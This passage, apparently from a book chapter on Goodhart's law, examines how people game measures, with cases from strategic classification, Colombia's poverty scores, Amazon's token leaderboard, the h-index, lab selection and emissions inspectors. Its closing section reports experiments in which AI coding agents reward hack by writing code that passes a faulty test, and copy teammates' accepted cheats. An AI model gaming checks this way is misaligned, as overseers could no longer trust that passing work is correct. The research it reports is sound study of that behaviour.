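The university can still accept the right pupils by moving the cut-off to 77. Anyone who would have scored 70 or more needs at most seven extra marks and will buy them, but a pupil who would have scored 69 needs eight and won't buy them. The decisions are then the same as with honest scores, but Ella has to pay 1.75 for a place she used to get for nothing.

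Hardt and colleagues extended this to rules that use many features at once. In the example of books in the home, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more. When each set of features has its own cost like this, and changing from one set to another costs only the difference, Jury can reduce all the features to one number and look for the best cut-off on it. The researchers proved that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule of this type from a limited set of examples. For costs in general, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning no fast method exists for all cases unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

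They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can get past a filter by removing a link to harmful software, for example, but this makes the message less useful to them. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of what spammers lose by it were partly wrong. These losses came from their own model, so we can learn little from the test about how real people respond to a cut-off.

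### Colombia's poverty score

Better evidence comes from Colombia, where in the 1990s the government sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The score combined answers to about two dozen questions about education, housing, utilities and household members. The central government designed the questionnaire and the computer program, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

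Because a low score brings the benefit here, gaming should produce too many scores at or just below 47 and too few just above it. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for this pattern in records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas.

The timing of the pattern is the most telling evidence. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received a presentation and a pamphlet that explained how to calculate the score. The number of people at each score showed no clear jump at 47 before then, but from 1998 it fell sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in later years.

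Colombia also had a recession in 1999, which could have made more families poor. To check this, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Each survey covered about 9,000 to 20,000 households, and nobody could gain a benefit through their answers. In all three, the number of households at each score changed smoothly around 47. A recession would also lower many scores a little, rather than cause a sudden drop in the number of households at one particular score.

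Two other explanations do not account for the jump at 47. The formula might produce some scores more often than others, but a count of the possible combinations of answers showed no such jump. Municipalities might also have become better at finding poor families, but within municipalities the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, apart from peaks around elections.

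The records also contained some clues about who had changed the scores. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so the manipulation must usually have been in the answers. Camacho and Conover then looked for municipalities where unusually many families had almost identical answers within a single month. They found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97 percent were below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997.

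In one municipality, the records showed interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker appeared on every record. This pattern suggests that somebody in the local administration copied one set of answers many times, since families could hardly have arranged it.

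The case also differs from the model of Hardt and colleagues, in which people stop at the cut-off because going further takes more effort or money. Someone typing in false answers can produce a score of 31 as easily as one of 47. Much of the gaming can therefore fall outside the pile of scores next to the cut-off, and a designer who looks only there will underestimate it.

Local politicians had a reason to help, since voters wanted the insurance. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections. This link disappeared when Camacho and Conover looked only at periods outside the six months before an election. They also found smaller jumps in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

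By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, in a country of around 40 million. Three million is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys.

The cut-off and the insurance existed before 1998, so the reward alone did not produce the jump. In the published version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2011) stress information as well as incentives. Knowing the formula made it possible to aim at a score. But the public was also learning in these years that a family needed a low score, not just an interview. Earlier, when many people believed that an interview was enough, some politicians had arranged large numbers of interviews shortly before elections. Growing demand for low scores may therefore have contributed to the jump, along with the release of the formula.

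The study shows clearly that scores moved, but it can't show how much less accurately they identified the poor as a result. Camacho and Conover note that if most of the three million were in real need and the formula had overlooked them, the manipulation may even have corrected some of the formula's mistakes. They say the manipulation was probably wasteful if people instead qualified through political connections, but they don't settle which happened.

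### Amazon's token ranking

A recent case from Amazon is less well documented. An internal ranking called Kirorank ordered employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for software developers. It measured activity in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), employees could also earn badges displayed within the company.

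Token use was the measure, and the goal was presumably useful work done with AI. Some employees reportedly set AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work on meaningless jobs to climb the ranking, a practice known in slang as "tokenmaxxing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Fortune). One employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated after managers said they were not using AI enough.

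Amazon said it did not use token counts to judge performance, but *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees worried managers were watching the counts anyway. People respond to the reward they expect, so saying that a measure doesn't count will not stop employees from gaming it if they don't believe the statement.

Amazon's case also differed from Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which responders bear the cost of their own gaming. Amazon paid for the computing, and an employee could automate the requests with little effort. One told reporters that doing so was the most fun they had had at work. When gaming costs responders almost nothing, they can do a great deal of it before the marginal cost reaches the marginal reward, even if the reward is only a badge.

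Amazon closed the ranking on 29 May 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *'We may be flying blind'* (2026). The internal announcement said that the ranking had served its purpose because employees now knew what AI could do for them. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and waste, and Osmonbekov writes that the closure followed concerns about unnecessary computing costs. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). His remark fits the employees' explanation better, though both explanations could be true. Amazon also said that employees had built the ranking as a trial and that the company had never formally approved it.

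In October 2026 Amazon published revised guidance for its software engineers. The accompanying memo, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls measures such as token use and lines of code "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. It warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. The memo also says that engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work should tell their managers why, and that this is not a failing.

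The memo nevertheless keeps the measures, saying that they correlate well with the results Amazon wants and will probably continue to for some time. It says managers should find out why some teams use AI least and check that the teams that use it most also deliver more. It also says engineers may reasonably consider these numbers, with care, when thinking about their careers. As *Human Resources Director* points out, it does not say whether the numbers count in formal reviews. An engineer reading this could easily conclude that the weight on token use is still above zero.

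The case shows that some people will inflate a number for a small reward when doing so takes little effort. It can't show how common this was, because the reports rely on a few unnamed employees and give no figures for how many people took part or how many tokens they wasted. It also can't show that token use became less informative. Some of the increase may have come from employees learning to use the tools well, and the ranking may have stayed roughly accurate for most of the company while a few people at the top cheated. To find out, Amazon would need to compare each employee's token use with their finished work before and during the ranking. Neither the memo nor the news reports include such figures, and the memo gives none for the correlation it relies on.

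## Why the best gamers gain most

When some people are better at gaming a measure than others, attaching a reward to it raises their scores much further. The ranking then changes, and the best gamers collect most of the benefit. If gaming raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same.

### What a high score is made of

Dev's natural level is 65 and Chloe's is 60, so Dev ranks higher when nothing depends on the exam. Each unit of weight adds 25 marks to Chloe's score but only 6 to Dev's. She passes him when β reaches about 0.26. At about 0.67 she also passes Ella, who knows the most mathematics in the group.

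For larger groups, it helps to use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The score is x = η + βγ, where η is natural level and γ is gaming ability. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the score is the variance of η plus β² times the variance of γ. If both variances are 1, the total is 1 + β², and the natural level's share of it, which equals the measure's informativeness, is 1/(1 + β²).

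| Weight β | Share due to natural level | Share due to gaming ability | Best guess of natural level for a score 2 points above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.0 above average |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.6 above average |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 above average |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.4 above average |

A high score can come from a high natural level, a high gaming ability, or both, and the designer sees only the total. Frankel and Kartik call this muddling in *Muddled Information*. At a weight of 2, a university would learn more from the marks about who had good exam coaching than about who knows mathematics.

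The formula includes how much gaming ability varies compared with natural level but not the average gaming ability, so a measure can lose a lot of information to a few skilled gamers even if most people leave it alone. Frankel and Kartik define k as the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of γ divided by that of η, multiplied by m, which is how easily everybody can manipulate the measure. The natural level's share is then 1/(1 + k²β²). If m is 1 and gaming ability varies half as much as natural level, a weight of 1 leaves the share at 80 percent, compared with 50 percent when the two vary equally. For the five pupils, k is about 1.1, which gives the informativeness of 0.45 in the first table.

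In *Muddled Information*, the people who read the scores know about gaming and discount high scores, which makes gaming less rewarding. Suppose a pupil gains s each time readers raise their estimate of her natural level by one point. With both variances at 1, an extra mark raises their estimate by 1/(1 + β²), so her reward for the mark is

β = s/(1 + β²)

The stakes s must grow fivefold, from 2 to 10, to double the weight β from 1 to 2. Readers' scepticism therefore slows the loss of information but doesn't prevent it, because the natural level's share still falls from 50 to 20 percent.

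This also means that one reader's use of a score can make it less useful to another. If employers start asking for the exam marks that a university already uses, pupils have more to gain from each mark and game more. The university then learns less from the same exam, although it has changed nothing. Frankel and Kartik describe this effect in general terms, with credit scoring as one application.

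Credit utilization, the share of a borrower's credit limit that is in use, shows why some people can game a measure more easily than others. A person who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit is using 90 percent of it. Spreading the same debt evenly over three such cards lowers the figure to 30 percent on each. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) describes this kind of move as a way to improve a credit score without becoming any less likely to default. It is easy for somebody who already has three cards and impossible for somebody who can get only one. The paper also quotes Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, who warned in 2017 that scoring models might no longer mean what they used to, since borrowers now work so hard on their scores. This was his impression, and he gave no measurement to support it.

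### Who comes out ahead

The cost of gaming takes half of what a pupil earns from it, which leaves her a net gain of

β²γ/2

A person's gain is proportional to their gaming ability. At a weight of 1, Chloe gains 12.5 and Ben gains 1, a gap of 11.5. At a weight of 2, they gain 50 and 4, a gap of 46. Doubling the weight quadruples the gap because each person adds twice as many points and each point is worth twice as much.

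So far everybody gains, which can't last if the designer notices that scores have gone up. Suppose the designer works out the average inflation and subtracts the corresponding reward from everybody. With an average gaming ability of γ̄, this reward is β²γ̄. A person's result, compared with a world where nobody games, is then

β²γ/2 − β²γ̄

This is positive only if γ is more than twice γ̄. People who are somewhat better than average at gaming still lose.

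In the next example the weight is 1. Nine people in ten have a gaming ability of 0.5 and the tenth has 5.5, so the average ability is 1.

| | Reward from gaming | Cost of gaming | Correction | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten (γ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| One in ten (γ = 5.5) | 5.5 | 2.75 | −1 | +1.75 |
| *Average* | *1* | *0.5* | *−1* | *−0.5* |

In a group of ten, nine people lose 6.75 between them and one person gains 1.75. The difference of 5 is what all ten spend on gaming, which benefits nobody. As with the lender's borrowers, any one of the nine would lose even more if they alone stopped gaming.

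The five pupils have an average gaming ability of 11, and only Chloe has more than twice that. After a correction she is 1.5 ahead, while Ella, with a gaming ability of 10, is 6 behind.

The factor of two comes from assuming that cost grows with the square of the points added. If it grows with the cube, people keep two thirds of the reward instead of half, and anyone with more than one and a half times the average gaming ability gains overall. The faster the cost grows, the closer this threshold gets to the average.

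Subtracting the average is also a crude correction, because it leaves the ranking as inaccurate as before. A designer can choose a better weight instead.

### Contests for a few places

Many rewards go to a fixed number of winners, and gaming does far more damage when that number is small. Suppose natural levels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only one person in ten can game the score, adding 2 to it, and this ability is unrelated to their natural level. A university admits the applicants with the highest scores.

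| Share admitted | Score needed | Places that go to gamers | Winners' average natural level, no gaming | Winners' average natural level, with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 19% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 61% | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| 2% | 2.90 | 92% | 2.42 | 1.59 |

When half of the applicants get in, nearly all of the gamers do, but they can fill at most a fifth of the places. Most of the people admitted would have got in anyway, so the university loses little.

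Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 applicants are admitted, and 1,000 of the applicants can game the measure. If nobody gamed, about 20 of the 200 places would go to people who can game and 180 to others. With gaming, gamers get about 183 places and others get 17. To get in, a person who can't game now needs a natural level of 2.90, which fewer than one in 500 people have, while a gamer needs only 0.90, which almost one in five have.

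Across all 10,000 applicants, the score still looks good, because the natural level accounts for about 74 percent of its variance. A designer who checked only this figure would not see that gamers hold more than nine tenths of the places.

The result depends on natural levels following a bell curve, where very high values are extremely rare. For quantities with a long tail of very high values, such as wealth, a fixed boost of 2 would matter less and less as the contest became more selective. The example also fixes the boost in advance, but in a real contest people would put more effort into gaming as the prize grew.

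Stronger competition also wastes more effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies tournaments in which candidates send costly signals and one wins the whole prize. With N candidates, exactly (N − 1)/N of the surplus is lost, so two candidates waste half of it and ten waste 90 percent. This loss comes from competing and is separate from whether the right person wins.

### When one group pays more to game

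The ability to game a measure often differs between social groups, because tutoring, spare time and information cost money. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) extends the game of Hardt and colleagues to two groups, A and B. Making the same change to their features is always at least as hard for members of B as for members of A. The designer knows how hard changes are for each group but has to use one rule for everybody, as anti-discrimination law often requires.

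In an invented example, a university wants to admit every pupil with a natural level of at least 60, and acceptance is worth 1 to a pupil. A pupil in group A gives up 0.1 for each extra mark, and a pupil in group B gives up 0.2. Pupils in A will therefore add up to 10 marks to get in, and pupils in B up to 5.

| Cut-off | Lowest natural level admitted, group A | Lowest natural level admitted, group B | Mistakes |
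|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Accepts pupils in A with 55 to 59 |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Accepts pupils in A with 57 to 59, rejects pupils in B with 60 and 61 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Rejects pupils in B with 60 to 64 |

A cut-off below 65 would let in unqualified pupils from both groups, and one above 70 would keep out qualified pupils from both, so the university has no reason to choose either. With any cut-off from 65 to 70, it accepts some unqualified members of A, rejects some qualified members of B, or both. It never rejects a qualified member of A or accepts an unqualified member of B. Hu and colleagues prove this for one feature with any costs that satisfy their condition, and for several features with linear costs. With two groups, the university can no longer get every decision right by moving the cut-off, as it could when all pupils had the same costs.

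Hu and colleagues show that paying part of group B's costs, though meant as a remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In their main example, features run from 0 to 1, and the designer minimizes mistakes plus part of the cost of the subsidy. Without a subsidy, the best cut-off is 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly and accepts some unqualified members of A. When the designer offers to pay about 44 percent of B's costs, the best cut-off rises to 0.546, because gaming now costs B less and the designer can guard against gaming by A at less risk to B.

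For a member of B with a natural level of 0.35, the subsidy raises the cost of getting in from 0.47 to 0.99, because the higher cut-off more than cancels the help. Members of B with natural levels between 0.30 and 0.348 are qualified but no longer get in. Members of A face the higher cut-off without a subsidy. The designer gains, but nobody in either group does.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so a designer who paid the subsidy and left the cut-off alone would avoid it. Hu and colleagues make much the same point.

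In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* of a rule as the average effort or expense a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not that person actually goes to it. When an institution raises its cut-off to protect itself from gaming, its decisions become more accurate up to a point and then less accurate, while the burden keeps rising. They prove that any rule more accurate than the one an institution would choose if it ignored gaming also imposes a higher burden.

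The *social gap* is the difference between two groups' burdens. If two groups are equally qualified but every change is κ (kappa) times as burdensome for one of them, the gap is κ − 1 times the smaller burden. In the example above, κ is 2. For a pupil with a natural level of 60, the burden of reaching a cut-off of 65 is 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. At a cut-off of 70, the burdens are 1 and 2, so the gap doubles from 0.5 to 1. Raising the cut-off to keep out gamers therefore falls hardest on qualified pupils in the group that finds gaming harder.

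One group can face a heavier burden than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues studied about 300,000 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with records of who later repaid. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so more of them would have to raise their scores to pass a given cut-off, such as the 58 that lenders typically required for their best rates. The gap in burden grew as the researchers raised the cut-off, and it grew faster when they assumed that Black borrowers also found each extra point harder to gain.

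The data show the difference in scores among people who repaid, but not what it costs anyone to raise a score. The researchers assumed a constant cost per point and tried several values, so the growing gap follows from both the scores and this assumption. It also depends on how you measure the harm. If you measure how well off qualified people end up, allowing for those who give up and incur no cost, the disadvantaged group still does worse, but the gap doesn't have to grow with the cut-off.

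### When good gamers are also good at the real thing

The table of shares at the start assumed that gaming ability and natural level are unrelated. They probably go together in college admissions, but on a sales platform they may be opposed, since Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. The correlation between the two, written ρ (rho), changes the informativeness to

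(1 + ρβ)² / (1 + β² + 2ρβ)

when both variances are 1.

| Weight β | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 57% |

A positive correlation ρ protects the ranking, because gaming mostly lifts people who were already near the top. Informativeness stays above ρ² however large the weight becomes, which is 25 percent when ρ is 0.5. If ρ were exactly 1, no information would be lost. This happened with the three companies whose profits were easier to inflate the larger they were.

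The same correlation makes the outcome more unequal. If one pupil is one standard deviation above average in both natural level and gaming ability, and another is one below in both, their scores differ by 2 when nothing is at stake and by 4 at a weight of 1. A university's exam could still identify able pupils well while the score gap between rich and poor applicants doubles.

If the correlation ρ is negative, a large enough weight β makes the measure misleading. For example, when ρ is −0.5, buyers can learn nothing about a product from its seller's rating if β is 2, and higher ratings go with worse products if β is larger.

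Gaming muddles the information in a score only if people differ in both their natural level and their skill at gaming, and the designer can't observe these differences. A skilled gamer with an ordinary natural level can then reach the same score as an unskilled gamer with a high one. In the best-known economic model of signalling, which Michael Spence published in 1973, people differ only in ability, and more able people find the signal easier to send. Observers can therefore work out everybody's ability from the signal, however much effort goes into it. A limit on scores can destroy information even when people don't differ in both ways, since everyone who reaches full marks looks the same.

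The designer must also care only about the natural level. Frankel and Kartik point out that the ability to study for a test may also help a student in later courses. If the goal is an equal mixture of natural level (η) and gaming ability (γ), with variances of 1 and no correlation, informativeness is 50 percent when nothing depends on the score and rises to 100 percent at a weight of 1. In Brazil, higher stakes made exam scores better at predicting how students did at university, even though the gap between rich and poor students widened.

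### The h-index

Scientists' careers depend on a measure, the *h-index*, that some of them can raise much more easily than others. It is the largest number h such that a scientist has published h papers with at least h citations each. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in decisions about jobs, promotions and grants.

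In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) tested whether the h-index still identifies respected scientists. They took 1,000 of the most highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they compared the ranking by h-index with a ranking by number of major honours, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

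| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, h-index and honours | 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 (2019) |
| All four fields, h-index and honours | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 (2019) |
| All four fields, h-index and honours five years later | 0.32 (2004) | 0.24 (2014) |

In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to zero within a decade. This looks like a textbook case of Goodhart's law. A measure is proposed, employers begin to reward it, and within fifteen years it no longer tracks what it was supposed to.

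Koltun and Hafner instead link the fall to a change in who is listed as an author. Large physics experiments list every member of the collaboration on every paper, and each member's h-index counts those papers in full. Among the highly cited physicists in the sample, the average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. By 2019, members of these collaborations commonly had an h-index above 80. When the researchers divided each paper's citations equally among its authors and recalculated the index, most of them scored below 20.

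The correlation between this adjusted index, called h-frac, and honours did not decline. Its average τ was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Citations therefore still indicate something about reputation if the credit is divided among co-authors. Very large collaborations are only part of the explanation, because the h-index's correlation with honours also fell sharply after the study excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper. The researchers see these collaborations as the extreme end of a general move towards longer author lists.

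In the model, joining a large collaboration gives a physicist a very high γ, since it brings hundreds of papers for little extra work. The scores have become muddled in the way Frankel and Kartik describe. But in their model people raise their scores because of the reward, and the study has no evidence on whether physicists did so. A particle accelerator needs thousands of people whether or not anybody counts their citations. Other citation measures also became less informative, which suggests a common cause more than a response to the h-index in particular.

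Rewards could still have contributed. In 1981 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price was already arguing that credit should be divided among authors, to discourage people from earning "false brownie points" through shared papers. Researchers who know that each co-authored paper counts in full have a reason to add names and to ask for their own to be added. Separating the effect of this incentive from the needs of large experiments would require comparing fields or countries where the h-index affects careers with others where it does not, which Koltun and Hafner did not do.

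The stability of h-frac is also weaker evidence than it appears, because few employers use it and scientists have had little reason to game it. The sample includes only people who were already highly cited by 2020. The h-index may be a poor predictor of which of them win prizes, but it could still help to distinguish an active researcher from an inactive one in an ordinary department.

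## How gaming spreads among those who are measured

So far, the amount of gaming has depended on the weight β and each responder's gaming ability γ. Gaming can also grow while both stay the same, because responders affect one another. Under *competition*, people game because they would otherwise lose to somebody who does. Under *selection*, those who score well get more jobs, funding or students, and their methods spread with them, even if nobody chose those methods for the sake of the score. Under *imitation*, people copy gaming they have seen. All three can happen at once, but they call for different evidence and remedies.

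### Two applicants and one place

Fay and Gil are equally good applicants for a single university place, which is worth 1 to each of them. The university takes whoever scores higher and tosses a coin if they tie. Gaming lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2 and is enough to beat a rival who doesn't game. The table shows Fay's payoff first and Gil's second.

| | Gil does not game | Gil games |
|---|---|---|
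| **Fay does not game** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Fay games** | 0.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If Gil doesn't game, Fay gets 0.8 by gaming and 0.5 otherwise. If Gil games, she gets 0.3 by gaming and nothing otherwise. Gaming leaves her 0.3 better off in both cases, so she games, and so does Gil. Each then gets 0.3, although each would have got 0.5 if neither had gamed. Together they spend 0.4 on gaming, and a coin toss still decides who wins. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to game wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it, because each would gain 0.3 by breaking it.

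Fay would game even if she were sure that Gil would not, so the table explains why everybody games but not how one person's gaming leads to another's. That can happen when the applicants are unequal. Suppose Ella, with a natural level of 70, competes with Dev, who has 65, and gaming adds 10 marks for the same cost of 0.2. Ella wins without gaming if Dev doesn't game, but if he does, she must game too or lose the place. If both game, Dev loses the place and still bears the cost, so he games only if he thinks she might not. In the only stable outcome, neither can predict what the other will do. Ella, the better applicant, games 80 percent of the time to defend her place, and Dev games 20 percent of the time.

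*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies a large population of applicants competing for a fixed number of places at a school. If effort is equally hard for everybody, applicants end up with the same chances of admission as if nobody had made any. The school can reduce the pressure to compete by admitting people partly at random, but the applicants it admits then have lower scores. Effort in this model is useful to the school, so it isn't pure gaming, but applicants gain nothing from it except their rank. Their chances would change if some could raise their scores more easily than others, as Chloe can.

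American car inspections offer some evidence that people act on the payoffs from gaming. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million exhaust tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that inspectors were more lenient where facilities faced more competition. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a strict garage risks losing customers to a lenient one.

Experiments suggest that competition alone has only a small effect on honesty and generosity. For *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed their own test of whether competition makes people behave less morally. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception. Across 18,123 participants, competition worsened behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition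 would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The amount of gaming under competition therefore probably depends on what people stand to gain or lose by it, and the prisoner's dilemma is an unfavourable case because each person gains by gaming.

### Laboratories that never cheat

Fay and Gil game the measure because they have compared their payoffs. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models scientists who make no such comparison. The measure is the number of papers a laboratory publishes, and the goal is true findings. All the laboratories are honest, and none changes its methods to publish more.

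The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how carefully it works. Careful work takes longer, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given period is

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Careful work also produces fewer *false positives*, results that appear to confirm a false hypothesis. The model's *power*, W, is the chance of confirming a hypothesis that is true. The chance of confirming one that is false is

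W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the main simulation, W stays at 0.8, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These assumptions give the following figures for three levels of effort.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
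| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes 68 papers per 100 periods, more than eight times as many as the careful one. About 8 of them report true findings, though readers can't tell which ones. That is still more than the careful laboratory's 5, because in the model the careless laboratory works faster without losing power.

All the laboratories start with an effort of 75. After each period, the model picks ten at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, much as a successful professor's student gets a job. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change. Some of these changes make a laboratory slightly less careful, so it publishes more and has more successors. Over a million periods, effort falls close to its minimum and most published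 findings are false.

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat earlier studies, and penalized a laboratory by 100 times the value of a paper whenever a repeat failed to confirm one of its findings. Effort still collapsed, although it fell more slowly when half of all studies were repeats.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and got the same main result in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). They also found a coding error in the simulation where the share of repeat studies could evolve. With the error fixed, laboratories for a time did almost nothing but repeat earlier work, because journals in the model accept every repeat study. These repeats were careless, however, and once effort had fallen far enough, careless new studies brought greater rewards. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, which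 leaves their conclusions unchanged.

The model shows that gaming does not require strategy. A responder, as defined here, knows the rule and acts on it. These laboratories do neither, but they still raise the measure without advancing the goal. It is enough that methods differ, that some score higher on the measure, and that newcomers inherit the methods of successful laboratories. The physicists with very high h-indexes could have gained their advantage this way, without anybody joining a large collaboration to raise their score.

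Gaming still spreads faster through strategy than through selection, because Fay can respond on the day the university announces its rule, whereas selection works only as careers begin and end. The remedies also differ, since an appeal to honesty might persuade Fay but would not change how already honest laboratories work.

The evidence that this has happened in real science is weaker than the model's logic. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure did not improve over five decades of warnings. It did not clearly fall either, although continuing selection for poor methods would suggest a decline. Methods may already have been about as poor as journals would tolerate, or something may have kept them from getting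 worse. Smaldino and McElreath point out that hiring committees also consider the quality of a scientist's work and the esteem of colleagues.

Selection should matter most where success depends on one number and successful people train their successors. Exam pupils don't train the next year's pupils, but selection can still act on their tutors, who stay from year to year. If families choose the tutor whose pupils got the highest marks, coaching that raises marks without teaching mathematics can spread even if every tutor believes in their method.

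### Inspectors who change employer

Imitation is hard to detect because people who game a measure often end up working together for other reasons. A lenient garage, for example, may attract inspectors who were already lenient. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) partly addressed this by following the same inspectors from one employer to another.

Pierce and Snyder used more than three million exhaust tests from a northern American state in 2003 and 2004. An inspector can make a dirty car pass with a temporary adjustment, or by testing a cleaner car in its place. The data don't record fraud, so the researchers treated unusually high pass rates as a sign of it, after allowing for each car's age, model and mileage. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, their later paper, supports this reading by reporting a sharp break in the results at the legal limit. When the state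 tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The 2008 study covered 1,104 inspectors who had worked for more than one employer and had carried out about 868,000 tests. Pierce and Snyder used the tests of a facility's other inspectors to estimate how lenient it was, then checked whether an inspector's pass rate changed with the employer. At a facility whose pass rate was 10 percentage points higher, the same inspector's rate was about 1.8 points higher.

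Inspectors thus mostly kept their old behaviour, moving less than a fifth of the way towards that of their new colleagues. The shift was more than three times as large at big facilities as at small ones, and much weaker among inspectors who carried out the most tests. It appeared almost at once and showed no sign of growing over time.

The shift was quick, which suggests that inspectors were adjusting to a new workplace more than gradually coming to see fraud as normal. They may have copied colleagues, followed the manager's instructions or responded to different pay, and Pierce and Snyder cannot separate these explanations. Facilities averaged only 1.6 inspectors on a given day, so an inspector often had no colleague to copy. Inspectors also chose their own job changes, and one who had become more lenient might have looked for a lenient employer. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition*,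 which also uses emissions tests, found that the match between an inspector's level of fraud and the employer's strongly affected how long the inspector stayed.

The study is good evidence that the workplace affects gaming, but weaker evidence of imitation. The effect may differ in size for inspectors who never change jobs, or for pupils, who have no employer telling them what to do.

### AI agents that see each other's work

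A researcher can control exactly what each AI agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model.

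The agents had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Under their instructions, agents could not write code to fit the tests and had to report any task they could not complete. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams that shared a record of members' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no examples to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

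Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may have prompted more cheating than others, which would exaggerate this difference. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, adding one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the most-used model and from 17 to 58 percent in another.

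An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed, and both seem to matter. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. Officials in Colombia gained a method in much the same way when they learned the formula for the poverty score.

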